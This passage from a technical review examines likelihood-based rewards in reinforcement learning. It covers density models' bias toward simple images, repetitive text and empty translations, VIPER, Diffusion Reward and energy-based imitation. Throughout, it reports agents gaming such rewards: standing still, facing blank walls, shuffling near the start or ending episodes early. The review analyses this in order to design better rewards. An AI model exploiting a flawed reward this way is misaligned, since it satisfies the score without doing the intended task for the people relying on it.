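Lu and colleagues also ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by likelihood under several kinds of model. The rankings largely followed file size after JPEG compression, with rank correlations of 0.90 for PixelCNN++, 0.76 for a diffusion model and 0.73 for iGPT, which predicts images pixel by pixel. One model, DINOv2, did not follow this pattern on CIFAR-10 but did on larger images.

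They then retrained some of the models on only the training image with the lowest likelihood. The resulting iGPT models ranked the test images in almost the same order as the fully trained one, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.96 at two stages of training. Glow's correlations were 0.84 and 0.89, but PixelCNN++'s dropped to 0.13. An untrained iGPT model did not produce this ranking, so it comes from training, though the content of the training images seems to matter little. If this carried over to video, a model of expert behaviour might mostly reward simple-looking scenes, whatever the experts had done. But these rankings compare very different pictures, and an agent usually chooses between frames that differ only slightly.

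Newer image generators have the same problem:

- *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) tested a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. It often reconstructed noisy pictures of textures accurately despite never having trained on them. Since its score comes from the reconstruction error, those pictures score well.
- *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) confirms the bias towards simple images in rectified flow, a type of flow-matching model.
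- *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) puts the failure on CIFAR-10 and SVHN at an AUROC below 10%. In other words, a random photograph outscores a random house number less than a tenth of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Within a dataset, a high score for simple images may be correct. An image's negative log-probability in bits is the length of its best possible compressed file, so an image with little in it should have a high probability. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, trained two networks on separate halves of a set of small ImageNet photographs. When each network had 100,000 training images, the two gave nearly the same log-probability to any given image. Small objects on blank backgrounds scored highest and dense textures lowest. The networks could share a bias, as Guth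 and colleagues acknowledge, but their agreement rules out an accident of one training set.

### Cartoons and blurred faces

Ordinary sampling rarely produces the samples to which a model assigns the highest density. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) built a sampler to generate such samples. It starts with a partly noisy image and removes the remaining noise without the usual randomness, which leads approximately to the most probable clean image. On CIFAR-10, none of the 512 ordinary samples they compared at each of several noise levels had a higher likelihood than this sampler's results.

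On larger images, the kind of image the sampler found depended on how much noise it started from. A lot of noise led to blank images, a moderate amount to cartoon-like drawings, and a little to blurry pictures. The training data contained no cartoons. Blurring photographs of faces always raised their likelihood, and more blur raised it further. Likelihood also had a 97% correlation with how little information an image contained, measured by the size of its PNG file. The 1,344 images in that comparison included heavily blurred ones, which probably makes the correlation higher than it would be for ordinary photographs.

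We should expect much of this even from a perfect model. Every face has some arrangement of hairs and pores, but each particular arrangement is improbable. A smooth face is like 1,000 heads in a row from a coin biased towards heads, which is more probable than any other single sequence but almost never occurs. In a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions, almost all samples lie about 55 units from the centre, yet the log density is about 1,536 nats higher at the centre than at a typical sample.

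Nobody can say how much of a blurred face's score comes from a degenerate mode and how much from an overrating error without knowing the true density of face photographs. The difference matters less to an agent than to a model builder, because the agent gets the same reward either way.

### Densities depend on how the data are stored

With continuous data, even the question of which outcome is most probable has no fixed answer. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, base their argument on the formula for changing variables. If $z = f(x)$ is an invertible way of rewriting the data, in one dimension the density becomes

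$$p_Z(z) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}.$$

Density falls where the new scale spreads values apart and rises where it squeezes them together. Suppose the brightness $x$ of a scene lies between 0 and 1 and has density $2x$, so that the brightest scenes have the highest density. A camera could record $x$, $x^2$ or $x^3$ without losing any information:

| What the camera records | Density | Scenes with the highest density |
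|---|---|---|
| $x$ | $2x$ | the brightest |
| $x^2$ | $1$ | none; all are equal |
| $x^3$ | $\dfrac{2}{3x}$ | the darkest |

All three densities are exactly right and describe the same scenes, but an agent that maximised likelihood would turn the lights on if it used the first camera and off if it used the third.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can give data almost any pattern of densities. A change of coordinates can also swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives numerical examples in which a density-based detector fails after such a change.

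A difference between two log-densities is the same in any coordinates, because the term $\ln|f'(x)|$ appears in both and cancels, so the KL divergence is too. This is another reason to include the entropy term in a likelihood reward, since without it the agent's best behaviour can depend on the data's file format.

Unlike continuous data, a sequence of tokens has a probability rather than a density, and relabelling the tokens doesn't change that probability. But the choice of categories still matters. Le Lan and Dinh mention that the choice of tokenisation, or even of language, changes the probabilities of texts with similar meanings.

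### Repetitive text and empty translations

The classic results for text date from 2019 and concern models that are now very old. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large continue 5,000 web passages by up to 200 tokens, using different methods to choose the tokens. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token each time. Beam search keeps several partial texts at once, so it finds more probable continuations. The researchers counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

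| Source of the text | Perplexity under GPT-2 | Repetitive continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling, 95% | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Beam search produces fewer repetitive texts than greedy decoding, but Holtzman and colleagues attribute the drop in repetition at larger beam sizes mostly to the texts being shorter. When the search kept 64 or more candidates, the model tended to stop generating immediately.

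At these perplexities, a 200-token text has a log-likelihood of about −503 nats if a human wrote it and −81 if greedy decoding produced it. Repetitive text gets such a high likelihood because each repetition tends to make the next one more probable, as Holtzman and colleagues found for most phrases they tested.

Researchers have disagreed about why models give repetitive text high likelihood. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) argues that training by likelihood gives repeated and common words too much probability. Holtzman and colleagues suspect that people avoid stating the obvious, so good writing is never the most probable text, and that larger models trained in the same way are unlikely to change this.

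A rough calculation supports Holtzman and colleagues, at least for long texts. Suppose a model writes 20 normal tokens and then repeats them until it reaches 200, giving each repeated token a probability of 95%. The repeated part has a negative log-likelihood of about 9 nats, compared with 453 for 180 tokens of human writing. The repetitive text would therefore have the higher likelihood even if the chance of starting to repeat were only 1 in $10^{190}$. No realistic improvement in accuracy would lower the model's estimate of that chance so far, since real web pages sometimes repeat themselves.

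The table does contain evidence of model error elsewhere. Samples from a perfect model would have the same average log-likelihood as human text, but plain samples from GPT-2 had almost twice the perplexity of human text. The model gave too much total probability to unlikely words. Nucleus sampling corrects this by drawing only from the smallest set of tokens that together have, for example, 95% of the probability. But it only changes how tokens are chosen, so a repetitive text still gets the same score from the model.

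A translation model's most probable output is often the empty string. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used a search guaranteed to find the most probable translation. Adding a token can only lower a translation's probability, so the search could discard any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one found so far. They tested a standard English–German model of the time on 2,169 English sentences. The empty string was the most probable translation for 51.8% of them, and for nearly all sentences longer than 40 tokens. Exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 30.3 for beam search with ten candidates.

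Ordinary beam search returned good translations, and no empty ones, only because it failed to find the model's most probable output 57.7% of the time.

Both faults probably contribute here. A larger model had an empty mode for only 25.8% of sentences, so some of the original rate was presumably due to model error. But a long sentence has many good translations that share the probability, as with Yoshida and colleagues' scientific abstracts. If a translation has 30 tokens with a probability of 0.6 each, its probability is about 1 in 4.5 million. An empty output that occurs once in a million examples would be more probable, even in a perfect model.

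These findings apply less clearly to current language models than to image models. Lu and colleagues assert that repetitive text still gets high likelihood but report no measurements. The best recent evidence comes from Cui and colleagues, who found that Qwen3-4B gave higher scores to repetitive responses.

### What the proposed repairs would do to a reward

Most fixes for this problem come from work on detecting unusual inputs. Using them as rewards is a harder test, because an agent will look for whatever still scores well.

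Dividing the log-likelihood by length removes the advantage of the empty string. In Stahlberg and Byrne's experiments on a subset of sentences, it raised the BLEU score of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4, just below the 37.0 of ordinary beam search. But in translation, the source sentence limits what the model can plausibly write. In open-ended writing, long repetitive text probably has the highest average log-likelihood per token, so an agent rewarded with that average could learn to repeat itself instead of writing nothing.

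**Typicality.** A typicality test asks whether an input's log-likelihood is close to the average for real data. The corresponding reward is

$$r(x) = -\,\big|\ln p(x) + H(p)\big|.$$

Rewarding typicality instead of likelihood would remove the advantage of blank images, because their likelihood is far too high to be typical. But a typicality test can fail even when no agent is trying to beat it. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) reports that, with a Glow model trained on celebrity faces, CIFAR images scored as more typical than real test faces.

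Guth and colleagues found that the log-probabilities of their ImageNet test images did not cluster around an average. The most probable image had about $10^{14{,}000}$ times the density of the least probable, a range of some 32,000 nats. A band of log-probabilities wide enough to include most real images would also include much else. An agent could move its score into the band by mixing simple and complicated things, for instance by facing a blank wall with a patterned cloth on part of it. Typicality, like density, depends on the coordinates.

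A likelihood-ratio reward is the difference between two models' log-probabilities, as in Jaegle and colleagues' method. But here the second model, called the background, learns from more general data instead of the agent's own observations.

If both models rate simple images highly, the bias largely cancels, and the ratio doesn't depend on how the data are stored. But Le Lan and Dinh point out that someone has to choose the background model, which amounts to guessing what bad inputs look like. Where neither model has seen any data, both likelihoods are extrapolations, and the reward is the difference between them.

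A fixed background also does not remove degenerate modes. For the weighted coin, with a fair coin as the background, the reward is $\ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.18$ for heads and $\ln(0.4/0.5) = -0.22$ for tails, so the agent still always picks heads. To remove that incentive, the background would have to change with the agent's behaviour.

**Correcting for complexity.** Instead of training a second model, a designer can use an ordinary file compressor as the background. If $L(x)$ is the compressed size in bits, the reward is

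$$r(x) = \ln p(x) + L(x)\ln 2.$$

A blank image compresses to almost nothing, so it would score about −0.6 bits per pixel value under the CIFAR-10 model. A typical test photograph would score higher if the compressor needed more than about 2.9 bits per value, which lossless formats such as PNG normally do. Random pixels would score about −7.8, since each value takes 8 bits to store but 15.8 bits to encode with the model. The agent would now gain most from images that the model predicts much better than the compressor does. Those might be expert-like scenes, but they might also be regular patterns that the compressor misses.

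Lu and colleagues argue that this correction leaves the preference for simplicity largely intact. Their corrected Glow score correlated at 0.96 with JPEG simplicity. A correction that cancelled complexity should have brought the correlation much closer to zero, so the result may be due more to how they scaled or signed the correction than to a flaw in the idea itself.

### From strange inputs to reachable states

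Karczewski and colleagues' sampler could change every pixel freely. A robot can only change what its camera sees by moving itself or the things around it. If $S$ is the set of outcomes the agent can bring about, then

$$\max_{x \in S} \ln p(x) \;\le\; \max_{x} \ln p(x).$$

A search over all inputs gives an upper limit on the reward and suggests what kinds of input earn it, but it doesn't show that the agent can reach them. For example, a robot arm can't make a kitchen look like a cartoon. However, a blank wall, a covered lens or a dark room may be easy to reach, and a designer can score such states before training begins.

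This distinction almost disappears for a language model. It can write any sequence of tokens, including an endless repetition or nothing, so it can produce any text that a search finds. Training may not lead it to that text, though. Stahlberg and Byrne's beam search missed the most probable translation for 53.62% of sentences, even with 100 candidates. A briefly trained agent could also miss the most probable text, so good behaviour early in training is weak evidence that the reward is sound.

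The image results also concern single pictures, whereas a video model usually scores each frame given the frames before it. Once the view is still, even a cluttered shelf may be as predictable as a blank wall, which is how VIPER's robot arm could get a high likelihood by barely moving. Turning the camera towards something simpler lowers the reward only during the turn, and any gain in predictability lasts for the rest of the run.

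## What did agents learn when video prediction models rewarded them?

Agents rewarded by a video prediction model have learned to balance poles, play Atari games and operate simulated robot arms at close to expert level without receiving the task's own reward. In other settings, they learned to stand still. The VIPER experiments produced both outcomes, and details such as the frame rate of the training videos could determine which one occurred. Two later groups that tried VIPER's reward on other tasks found that agents did better without it.

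### From video frames to a reward

VIPER needs videos of experts but no record of the experts' actions. Escontrela and colleagues turn the videos into a reward in four steps:

1. A network called a VQ-GAN compresses each 64 × 64 image into a grid of codes, each with 1,024 possible values. The grid is 8 × 8 for simple scenes and 16 × 16 for more detailed ones.
2. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learns to predict these codes one at a time, row by row, from the earlier codes and the preceding frames. It also receives a label for the task.
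3. While the agent trains, the frozen transformer computes the log-probability of each new frame's codes. It uses a window of 16 frames, or four for the robot arms.
4. The agent's reward is this log-probability plus an exploration bonus with weight β:

$$r_t = \ln p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{t-k},\dots,x_t) + \beta\, r_t^{\text{expl}}.$$

The reward uses the probability of the frame's codes because computing the exact probability of the image would require summing over every combination of codes that could produce it, which is too much computation. If the model assigned equal probability to all 1,024 possible values of each of the 64 codes, the frame would score 64 × ln(1/1,024) = −444 nats, while a frame it predicted with certainty would score 0.

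### Expert-level control on 28 tasks

Of the 28 tasks, 15 came from the DeepMind Control Suite, which simulates simple bodies and machines, seven were Atari games, and six were robot-arm tasks from the RLBench benchmark. For the Control Suite and Atari tasks, Escontrela and colleagues recorded 1,000 episodes per task from agents trained on the true task reward and kept the best 50 or 100 as expert videos. For the robot-arm tasks, a motion planner with full access to the simulation produced 100 demonstrations per task.

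The main comparison was with Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), which trains a second network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's and rewards the agent when that network fails. VIPER did better than AMP on the control tasks and the Atari games, and came close to the experts on both. On the robot-arm tasks, it even beat agents trained on the true reward. VIPER gives feedback at every step, whereas the true reward arrives only after a long sequence of correct actions.

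AMP did far worse when it had videos of all the tasks than when it had only the relevant ones. Escontrela and colleagues suspect that AMP's second network learned to reject every frame from the current task, which would leave the agent with no useful signal. They also stopped the AMP runs on the control tasks early because of poor performance, so the comparison was with an AMP that was working poorly.

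VIPER generalised to some extent to new combinations of robot arm and task. One of its video models was trained on videos of one type of arm doing 23 tasks and another type doing 30, with 20 tasks in common. An agent rewarded by this model learned a saucepan task with an arm that was never shown doing that task in the training videos.

These are strong results, but the conditions were favourable. The experts in the training videos performed the same tasks in the same simulators, and for most tasks someone first had to train an expert with the reward that VIPER is meant to replace. Escontrela and colleagues acknowledge that such videos are not readily available in the real world.

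### Why the robot arms stood still

Robot arms rarely moved when the video model learned from footage at the full frame rate. Escontrela and colleagues suspect this was partly because the arms started slowly in the demonstrations and the simulator ran many steps per second. To fix this, they used only every fourth frame, both to train the video model and to compute the reward.

No demonstration shows an arm that never moves, so a perfect model with a long memory would give a motionless run a very low probability. But this model's window had only four frames. Suppose every demonstrator starts moving within ten time steps. Four neighbouring frames span three steps, so the model gives another still frame the same high probability whether the arm has been still for three steps or 300. Four frames taken four steps apart span twelve steps. Since no demonstration starts with twelve still steps,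 the model should then give another still frame a low probability.

Agents also often ended up in a stationary pose when Escontrela and colleagues replaced the transformer with a deterministic predictor. This network makes a single guess about the features of upcoming frames, and the agent gets more reward the more accurate the guess is.

Rewarding an agent for matching a single prediction can favour stillness even if the experts are never still. Suppose half of them move a hand one unit left and half move it one unit right. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the midpoint. A still hand matches it exactly, while both expert movements miss it by one unit. A model that predicts probabilities would assign 50% to left, 50% to right and 0% to stillness.

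If the model received no past frames, the reward would be the likelihood of a single image, and an agent could earn a high reward by holding the most probable pose. Giving the model more past frames improved performance on the control tasks, though with diminishing returns.

### The scoreboard in Pong

In the expert videos of Pong, the opponent never scored. When the opponent scored during training, the agent tended to play more erratically. Hiding the scoreboard from the video model improved performance and generally made the learned policies more stable.

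The problem was the noisier reward. A fixed penalty for an unfamiliar score would not alter which move is best, because the agent can't change the score until the next point. The transformer's design may have made the noise worse. The model predicts codes row by row from the top of the screen, where the score is, so an unfamiliar digit can affect its predictions for everything below, including the ball and the paddles.

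This is a weakness of learning only from the best episodes. An agent in training makes mistakes that the experts never made, and it most needs a reliable reward when it makes them. Masking the scoreboard worked because someone knew which part of the image to ignore.

The number of codes per frame and the type of prediction model also mattered. With too few codes, the encoded image left out the ball in Breakout, another Atari game, so the reward could not depend on where the ball was. MaskGIT, a model that predicts many codes in parallel, performed much worse than the transformer, possibly because its likelihoods were noisier. None of the experiments isolates the pull towards predictable states that Escontrela and colleagues warn about. Noisy demonstrations could also cause this pull.

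### A novelty bonus is only a stand-in for entropy

Without the exploration bonus, the agents' behaviour collapsed. Performance improved as the weight on the bonus increased, and weighting the bonus and the likelihood equally worked well.

The KL identity includes the entropy of the agent's observations, but Escontrela and colleagues used two existing novelty bonuses instead. One was the disagreement bonus described earlier. The other, Random Network Distillation (RND), trains a network to reproduce the outputs of a fixed random network on the frames the agent has seen. The agent's bonus is the trained network's error, which is large for new kinds of frame and shrinks as they become familiar.

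The RND bonus fades once the agent has seen an outcome many times, like the disagreement bonus in the corridor with the lamp, but an entropy term does not. For an agent that picks heads 60% of the time with the weighted coin, the entropy term adds 0.51 for heads and 0.92 for tails. These amounts cancel the likelihood rewards, so the agent has no reason to change, however long it trains. A β of 1 also doesn't mean the same as a weight of 1 in the KL identity, because a novelty bonus is not measured in nats.

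VIPER may have worked so well because the most probable behaviour was good enough on these tasks, and the bonus mainly helped agents find it. A task such as balancing a pole may not need much variety. The collapse without a bonus also fits this explanation, because an agent that doesn't explore can get stuck with poor behaviour early in training. Separating the two effects would require measuring how large the bonus still was at the end of training.

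### Rewarding the model's certainty

Likelihood rewards can also penalise good behaviour that is new to the video model. In *Diffusion Reward*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used VIPER's log-likelihood reward to score expert videos of seven robot-arm tasks. The reward was much lower for videos the model had not trained on than for those it had, even though all of them showed optimal behaviour.

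Their remedy is to reward the model's certainty about what comes next. A diffusion model takes the last two frames and generates a possible next frame from noise. The reward is an estimate of the negative conditional entropy:

$$-H\big(p(\cdot \mid \text{past})\big) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(\cdot \mid \text{past})}\big[\ln p(x \mid \text{past})\big].$$

This is the log-likelihood reward averaged over the frames the model would generate. The agent's real next frame affects the reward only later, as one of the past frames the model conditions on.

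Suppose 90% of experts pass an obstacle on the left and 10% on the right. A log-likelihood reward is −0.11 for left and −2.30 for right, while the certainty reward is −0.33 for both. The certainty reward therefore penalizes an unusual but valid choice less than log-likelihood does. It also penalizes a rare mistake less, unless the mistake makes the following frames harder to predict.

Huang and colleagues' method relies on mistakes making the model's predictions more varied. To check this, they replaced experts' actions with random ones and measured how much the model's predictions varied from the same starting frames. On a scale of visual difference called LPIPS, the variation was 0.017 for expert videos, 0.037 with 25% random actions and 0.065 with 75%. It was slightly lower, 0.060, when all the actions were random.

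The full reward combines the certainty reward (rescaled to a standard range and weighted 0.05), the RND novelty bonus (weighted 0.95), and a reward of 1 from the environment for success. The novelty bonus had a weight of zero in one task, turning a pen in a robot hand, because a large bonus could lead the hand to drop the pen.

Huang and colleagues tested Diffusion Reward on ten tasks. Seven were gripper tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, such as pulling a lever or pushing a coffee mug. In the other three, from the Adroit benchmark, a simulated hand had to open a door, hammer a nail or turn a pen. Diffusion Reward performed 38% better than the best competing method on MetaWorld and 35% better on Adroit.

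They then tried both types of reward with both types of video model on the door and hammer tasks. They concluded that diffusion models gave more informative rewards than transformers, and that rewarding certainty led to better exploration than rewarding log-likelihood.

But part of the benefit may come from noise in the reward. Each certainty estimate uses a single generated frame, so it varies at random. When Huang and colleagues removed this randomness, performance fell. When they averaged four generated frames, which should estimate the entropy more accurately, learning stalled midway, although the final performance was satisfactory. A better estimate should not have slowed learning if entropy alone explained the benefit.

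### What does a certainty reward give for a static scene?

Replacing likelihood with certainty as the reward does not remove the incentive to freeze. The entropy of a set of codes can't be negative, so the highest possible certainty reward before rescaling is 0, when the model gives one next frame a probability of 100%. Suppose that after two identical frames the model gives a third identical frame a probability of 99% and one alternative the remaining 1%. Staying still would then earn a certainty reward of −0.06 per step or a log-likelihood reward of −0.01, both close to the maximum of 0.

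A motionless agent would earn less only if stillness were unfamiliar enough to make the model's predictions vary. If the experts sometimes pause, or hold their position at the end, the model has trained on plenty of still frames. Huang and colleagues compared expert videos with videos of random movement, which gives little evidence of how the model would reward an agent that does nothing.

Huang and colleagues found that on two door-opening tasks, the certainty reward fell in the final stage of successful runs. They think this was because the door's movement was hard to model. An agent that stopped just before the door moved would avoid this drop, so it needs another reason to finish. The reward for success provides one, and performance fell sharply when they removed it. Performance fell less on the door task. They suggest this was because the novelty bonus already encouraged the agent to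 open the door.

Diffusion Reward also conflicts with the KL identity, which adds the entropy of the agent's observations. If the agent imitated the experts perfectly and the model were perfect, that entropy would equal the average entropy of the model's predictions, which Diffusion Reward subtracts. Even then, the randomly flickering lamp from the earlier example would lower the reward by 0.69 nats per step.

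A later comparison fits this account. In *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared Diffusion Reward with their own system, GenReward. The first two tasks in their table used simulated bodies in front of distracting backgrounds.

| Task | Task reward alone | Diffusion Reward | GenReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk (total reward) | 640 | 28 | 782 |
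| Hopper Stand (total reward) | 646 | 776 | 821 |
| Adroit door (success) | 60% | 0% | 90% |
| MetaWorld reach (success) | 25% | 60% | 85% |

Diffusion Reward helped an agent stay upright but failed badly when the agent had to walk, as we would expect from a reward for predictability. Still, these are only two tasks, and Wang and colleagues don't describe what the agent did when it failed to walk. The 0% on the door task is also hard to reconcile with Huang and colleagues' success on a version of the same task, so the method seems sensitive to its setup.

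### Why VIPER beat AMP in one paper and lost to it in another

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, VIPER did worse than AMP and worse than a novelty bonus without a video model. They attribute this to the scale of VIPER's reward, since log-likelihoods vary greatly between tasks and can outweigh the novelty bonus. The log-likelihood of a 64-code frame can range from 0 to −444 nats or lower, so even with a weight of 0.05 the range would be more than 20 times the reward for success. Rescaling the reward improved VIPER's results, especially on the coffee and pen tasks, but VIPER still did worse than Diffusion Reward.

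The two papers also tested different things:

| | VIPER experiments | Diffusion Reward experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Control Suite, Atari, RLBench | MetaWorld, Adroit |
| Expert videos per task | 50 to 100 | 20 or 50 |
| Task labels on the videos | Yes | No |
| True reward for success | Not used | Added to every method |

Without task labels, a video model can't reliably identify the task, so it may assign high likelihood to frames from a different one. The added success reward probably matters more. Escontrela and colleagues tested whether a likelihood reward can teach a task by itself, while Huang and colleagues tested whether it helps an agent that is also rewarded for success. A likelihood reward can do well on the first test and badly on the second, because an agent rewarded for predictable frames may take longer to first succeed than one rewarded for novelty. The success reward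 also gave AMP information about success that it had lacked in the VIPER experiments. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributed.

VIPER and Diffusion Reward did even worse in more recent tests. In *TeViR* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues trained agents on eight MetaWorld tasks without the success reward. With either method, agents failed to solve most of the tasks within two million steps. On a door-closing task, the agent with Diffusion Reward learned the right behaviour and then lost it.

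In *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the benchmark's own reward and used the same exploration method for every agent. Their table of final success rates includes their own system, DiTaR.

| Reward | MetaWorld, 12 tasks | ManiSkill, 4 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark reward only | 56.8% | 74.6% |
| With VIPER | 39.9% | 40.9% |
| With Diffusion Reward | 13.1% | 30.8% |
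| With DiTaR | 94.3% | 87.5% |

Adding VIPER's reward lowered performance by 17 percentage points on one benchmark and 34 on the other, and adding Diffusion Reward lowered it by about 44 on both. All these tests come from researchers with a competing method, who had more reason to tune their own system than the older ones. But a useful reward should not need perfect tuning to beat no reward. VIPER's success on its original 28 tasks is therefore weaker evidence about new tasks than it first seemed.

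### Rewarding a change in likelihood

Li and colleagues argue that an absolute score shows how well a scene agrees with the model but not whether the agent is making progress. DiTaR keeps a score similar to a likelihood and rewards only its change. A flow-matching model predicts features of the video that are relevant to the task, and the prediction error $\varepsilon_t$ gives the score and the reward:

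$$\phi_t = e^{-\varepsilon_t}, \qquad r_t = \phi_t - \phi_{t-\Delta t}.$$

If $\Delta t$ is one step, the undiscounted rewards over a run add up to $\phi_T - \phi_0$, because the scores in between cancel. An agent can therefore no longer collect steady reward by freezing in a predictable scene, since its score stays high but doesn't rise. DiTaR also trained on far more varied videos than VIPER did in this comparison, and it filters out irrelevant visual detail, so the formula can't explain all of its advantage.

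*CoRe* (2026) reports the same problem and a similar solution in training video generators rather than agents. Its reward comes from a network that learns to distinguish real videos from generated ones. When the generator had to reach a fixed score, its videos became more still, and a measure of their motion fell from 68.1 to 56.9. When it only had to match the score of a corresponding real video, the measure was 69.4. This reward is not a likelihood, so the problem is not unique to likelihood rewards.

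### Comparing the agent with a generated video

Likelihood is also a less useful reward when the video model is large and general, because failures can be likely too. VIPER's model learned only from experts, so the behavior it rated as likely was expert behavior. A model trained on internet videos should also rate a robot dropping a cup as quite likely. A text description of the task can narrow down which behavior gets a high score. *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning* (2024) keeps a reward based on denoising and computes it with a frozen text-to-video model over short windows of frames. The windows are needed because single images don't reliably show speed or direction.

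Most of the newer systems instead use a video model to show what success would look like, then reward the agent for resembling it. These are similarity rewards, and they don't require anyone to compute a likelihood:

- **TeViR** generates eight key frames from the first camera image and a description of the task. The agent earns reward for resembling these frames and for reaching later ones in order.
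- **GenReward** fine-tunes CogVideoX, a large video generator, on robot videos. It compares the agent's recent frames with a generated video, and also rewards actions that make a chosen frame of that video more likely to be reached.
- **DEG**, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Dual-Granularity Contrastive Reward via Generated Episodic Guidance for Efficient Embodied RL*, adapts a 14-billion-parameter generator with only three to five expert clips per task. It makes a new guidance video for every episode, and its main reward is the gain in similarity to the current target frame.
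- **Dream2Reward**, by Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), predicts how the scene would change if the task were going well and compares this with the real change in direction and size.

In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), one model produces an imagined video and a set of actions, and a frozen world model predicts what those actions would cause. The reward depends on how closely the video matches this prediction and on whether the result matches a final goal image. The part that generates the video stays frozen, so the agent can't raise its reward by generating an easier video. *GenRM-Flow* (2026) still uses a likelihood-like reward, training video generators with a model's prediction error relative to a reference model.

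The formulas imply different rewards for an arm that never moves:

| System | Type of reward | What a motionless arm earns |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER | Likelihood | Close to the maximum, if the model expects stillness |
| Diffusion Reward | Certainty of a video model | Close to the maximum, if the model is sure of the next frame |
| DiTaR | Change in a likelihood-like score | About zero |
| TeViR | Similarity to a generated video | A high similarity score, but little for progress |
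| DEG | Gain in similarity to a generated video | About zero from the main reward |
| Dream2Reward | Similarity to a predicted change | −0.3 per step, if the model predicts movement |

How well a similarity reward works depends on the quality of the video behind it. Wang and colleagues tested GenReward with hallucinated videos in which objects teleported. On a pick-and-place task, agents scored 454 with the ordinary task reward alone, 574 with the faulty videos added and 796 with good ones. The faulty videos still helped, but only about a third as much as the good ones. These agents also received the ordinary task reward throughout, and the video-based reward arrived only once every 128 steps, so the test doesn't show what an agent would do if its only reward came from a hallucinated video.

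In a harsher test of TeViR, with no task reward, Chen and colleagues replaced some generated frames with irrelevant ones or put frames in the wrong order. With one frame in eight wrong, success fell from 100% to 87% on a handle-pressing task and from 97% to 57% on a window-closing task. With two in eight wrong, it fell to 27% and 33%. Moderate random noise did much less damage, and success stayed at 90% or more on both tasks when the signal was 100 times as strong as the noise. Such noise blurs the target but doesn't give the agent a different one to copy, as a wrong frame does.

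## What do agents learn from density models of demonstrated motion and actions?

A density model can learn from the positions and velocities of an expert's joints instead of from video. This data doesn't include backgrounds or scoreboards, so they no longer affect the reward. It is also smaller, since a simulated humanoid's state takes about a hundred numbers and even a small colour video frame takes thousands. Agents rewarded this way have learned to walk, run and punch. Some have also shuffled back and forth near the starting point or learned to end their episodes early.

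Researchers use two main designs. In one, they fit a density model to the demonstrations and then freeze it, as in VIPER. In the other, as in AMP, they keep retraining a classifier, called a discriminator, to tell the agent's motion from the experts'.

### An energy model fitted once

An energy-based model gives each combination of state and action, $x$, a number $E(x)$ that is low for common combinations and high for rare ones. The density is

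$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing $Z$ would require a sum over every possible $x$. But $\ln p(x) = -E(x) - \ln Z$, and $\ln Z$ is the same for every $x$, so $-E(x)$ can serve as a likelihood reward without it.

Liu, He and colleagues (2021), in *Energy-Based Imitation Learning*, fit the energy by denoising score matching. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to a demonstrated $x$, which gives a noisy point $y$, and train the network to reduce

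$$\big\| x - y + \sigma^2 \nabla E(y) \big\|^2.$$

This is zero when a step downhill in energy, $-\sigma^2\nabla E(y)$, leads from the noisy point back to the clean one. The network learns the slope of the log-density, which doesn't involve $Z$ because a constant has no slope. The agent then trains on a linear function of $-E$ plus a bonus for entropy in its actions. This objective bounds the reverse KL but leaves out the entropy of the states, so it can make an agent avoid unpredictable states, as in the corridor with the lamp.

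Liu and colleagues compared this reward with several discriminator methods, including the widely used Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL). Each agent had four demonstrations. The table shows some of the agents' scores under the true task reward.

| Task | Demonstrations | Frozen energy | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | Suboptimal | 2,335 | 329 | 2,637 |
| Hopper | Suboptimal | 1,041 | 1,673 | 1,407 |
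| Walker2d | Optimal | 3,027 | 4,093 | 4,807 |
| Hopper | Optimal | 2,402 | 3,118 | 3,286 |
| LunarLander | Optimal | 238 | −86 | 255 |

Liu and colleagues also scored agents differently for the two sets of demonstrations, using the agent at the end of training for suboptimal demonstrations and the best saved version for optimal ones. They mention that GAIL did well at first on some tasks and then got worse, so part of the frozen model's large lead on Walker2d may come from its stability rather than a better reward.

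On some tasks, agents learned more when the reward came from a half-trained energy model than from a fully trained one, because the fully trained model gave useful differences in reward only close to the demonstrations. In a task where a point moved around a plane and the reward depended only on its position, the agent tended to go back and forth near the start, so Liu and colleagues had to add a reward for exploring along one axis.

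### NEAR: one network for many amounts of noise

Score matching trains the network only on points near the demonstrations. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, an agent whose motion is 1 unit from the nearest demonstration is 100 standard deviations away. The network wasn't trained there, so its output may be flat or arbitrary, which gives the agent no reliable signal of improvement. Noise with a standard deviation of 20 would cover the agent's uncoordinated early motion but blur the difference between a good step and a stumble.

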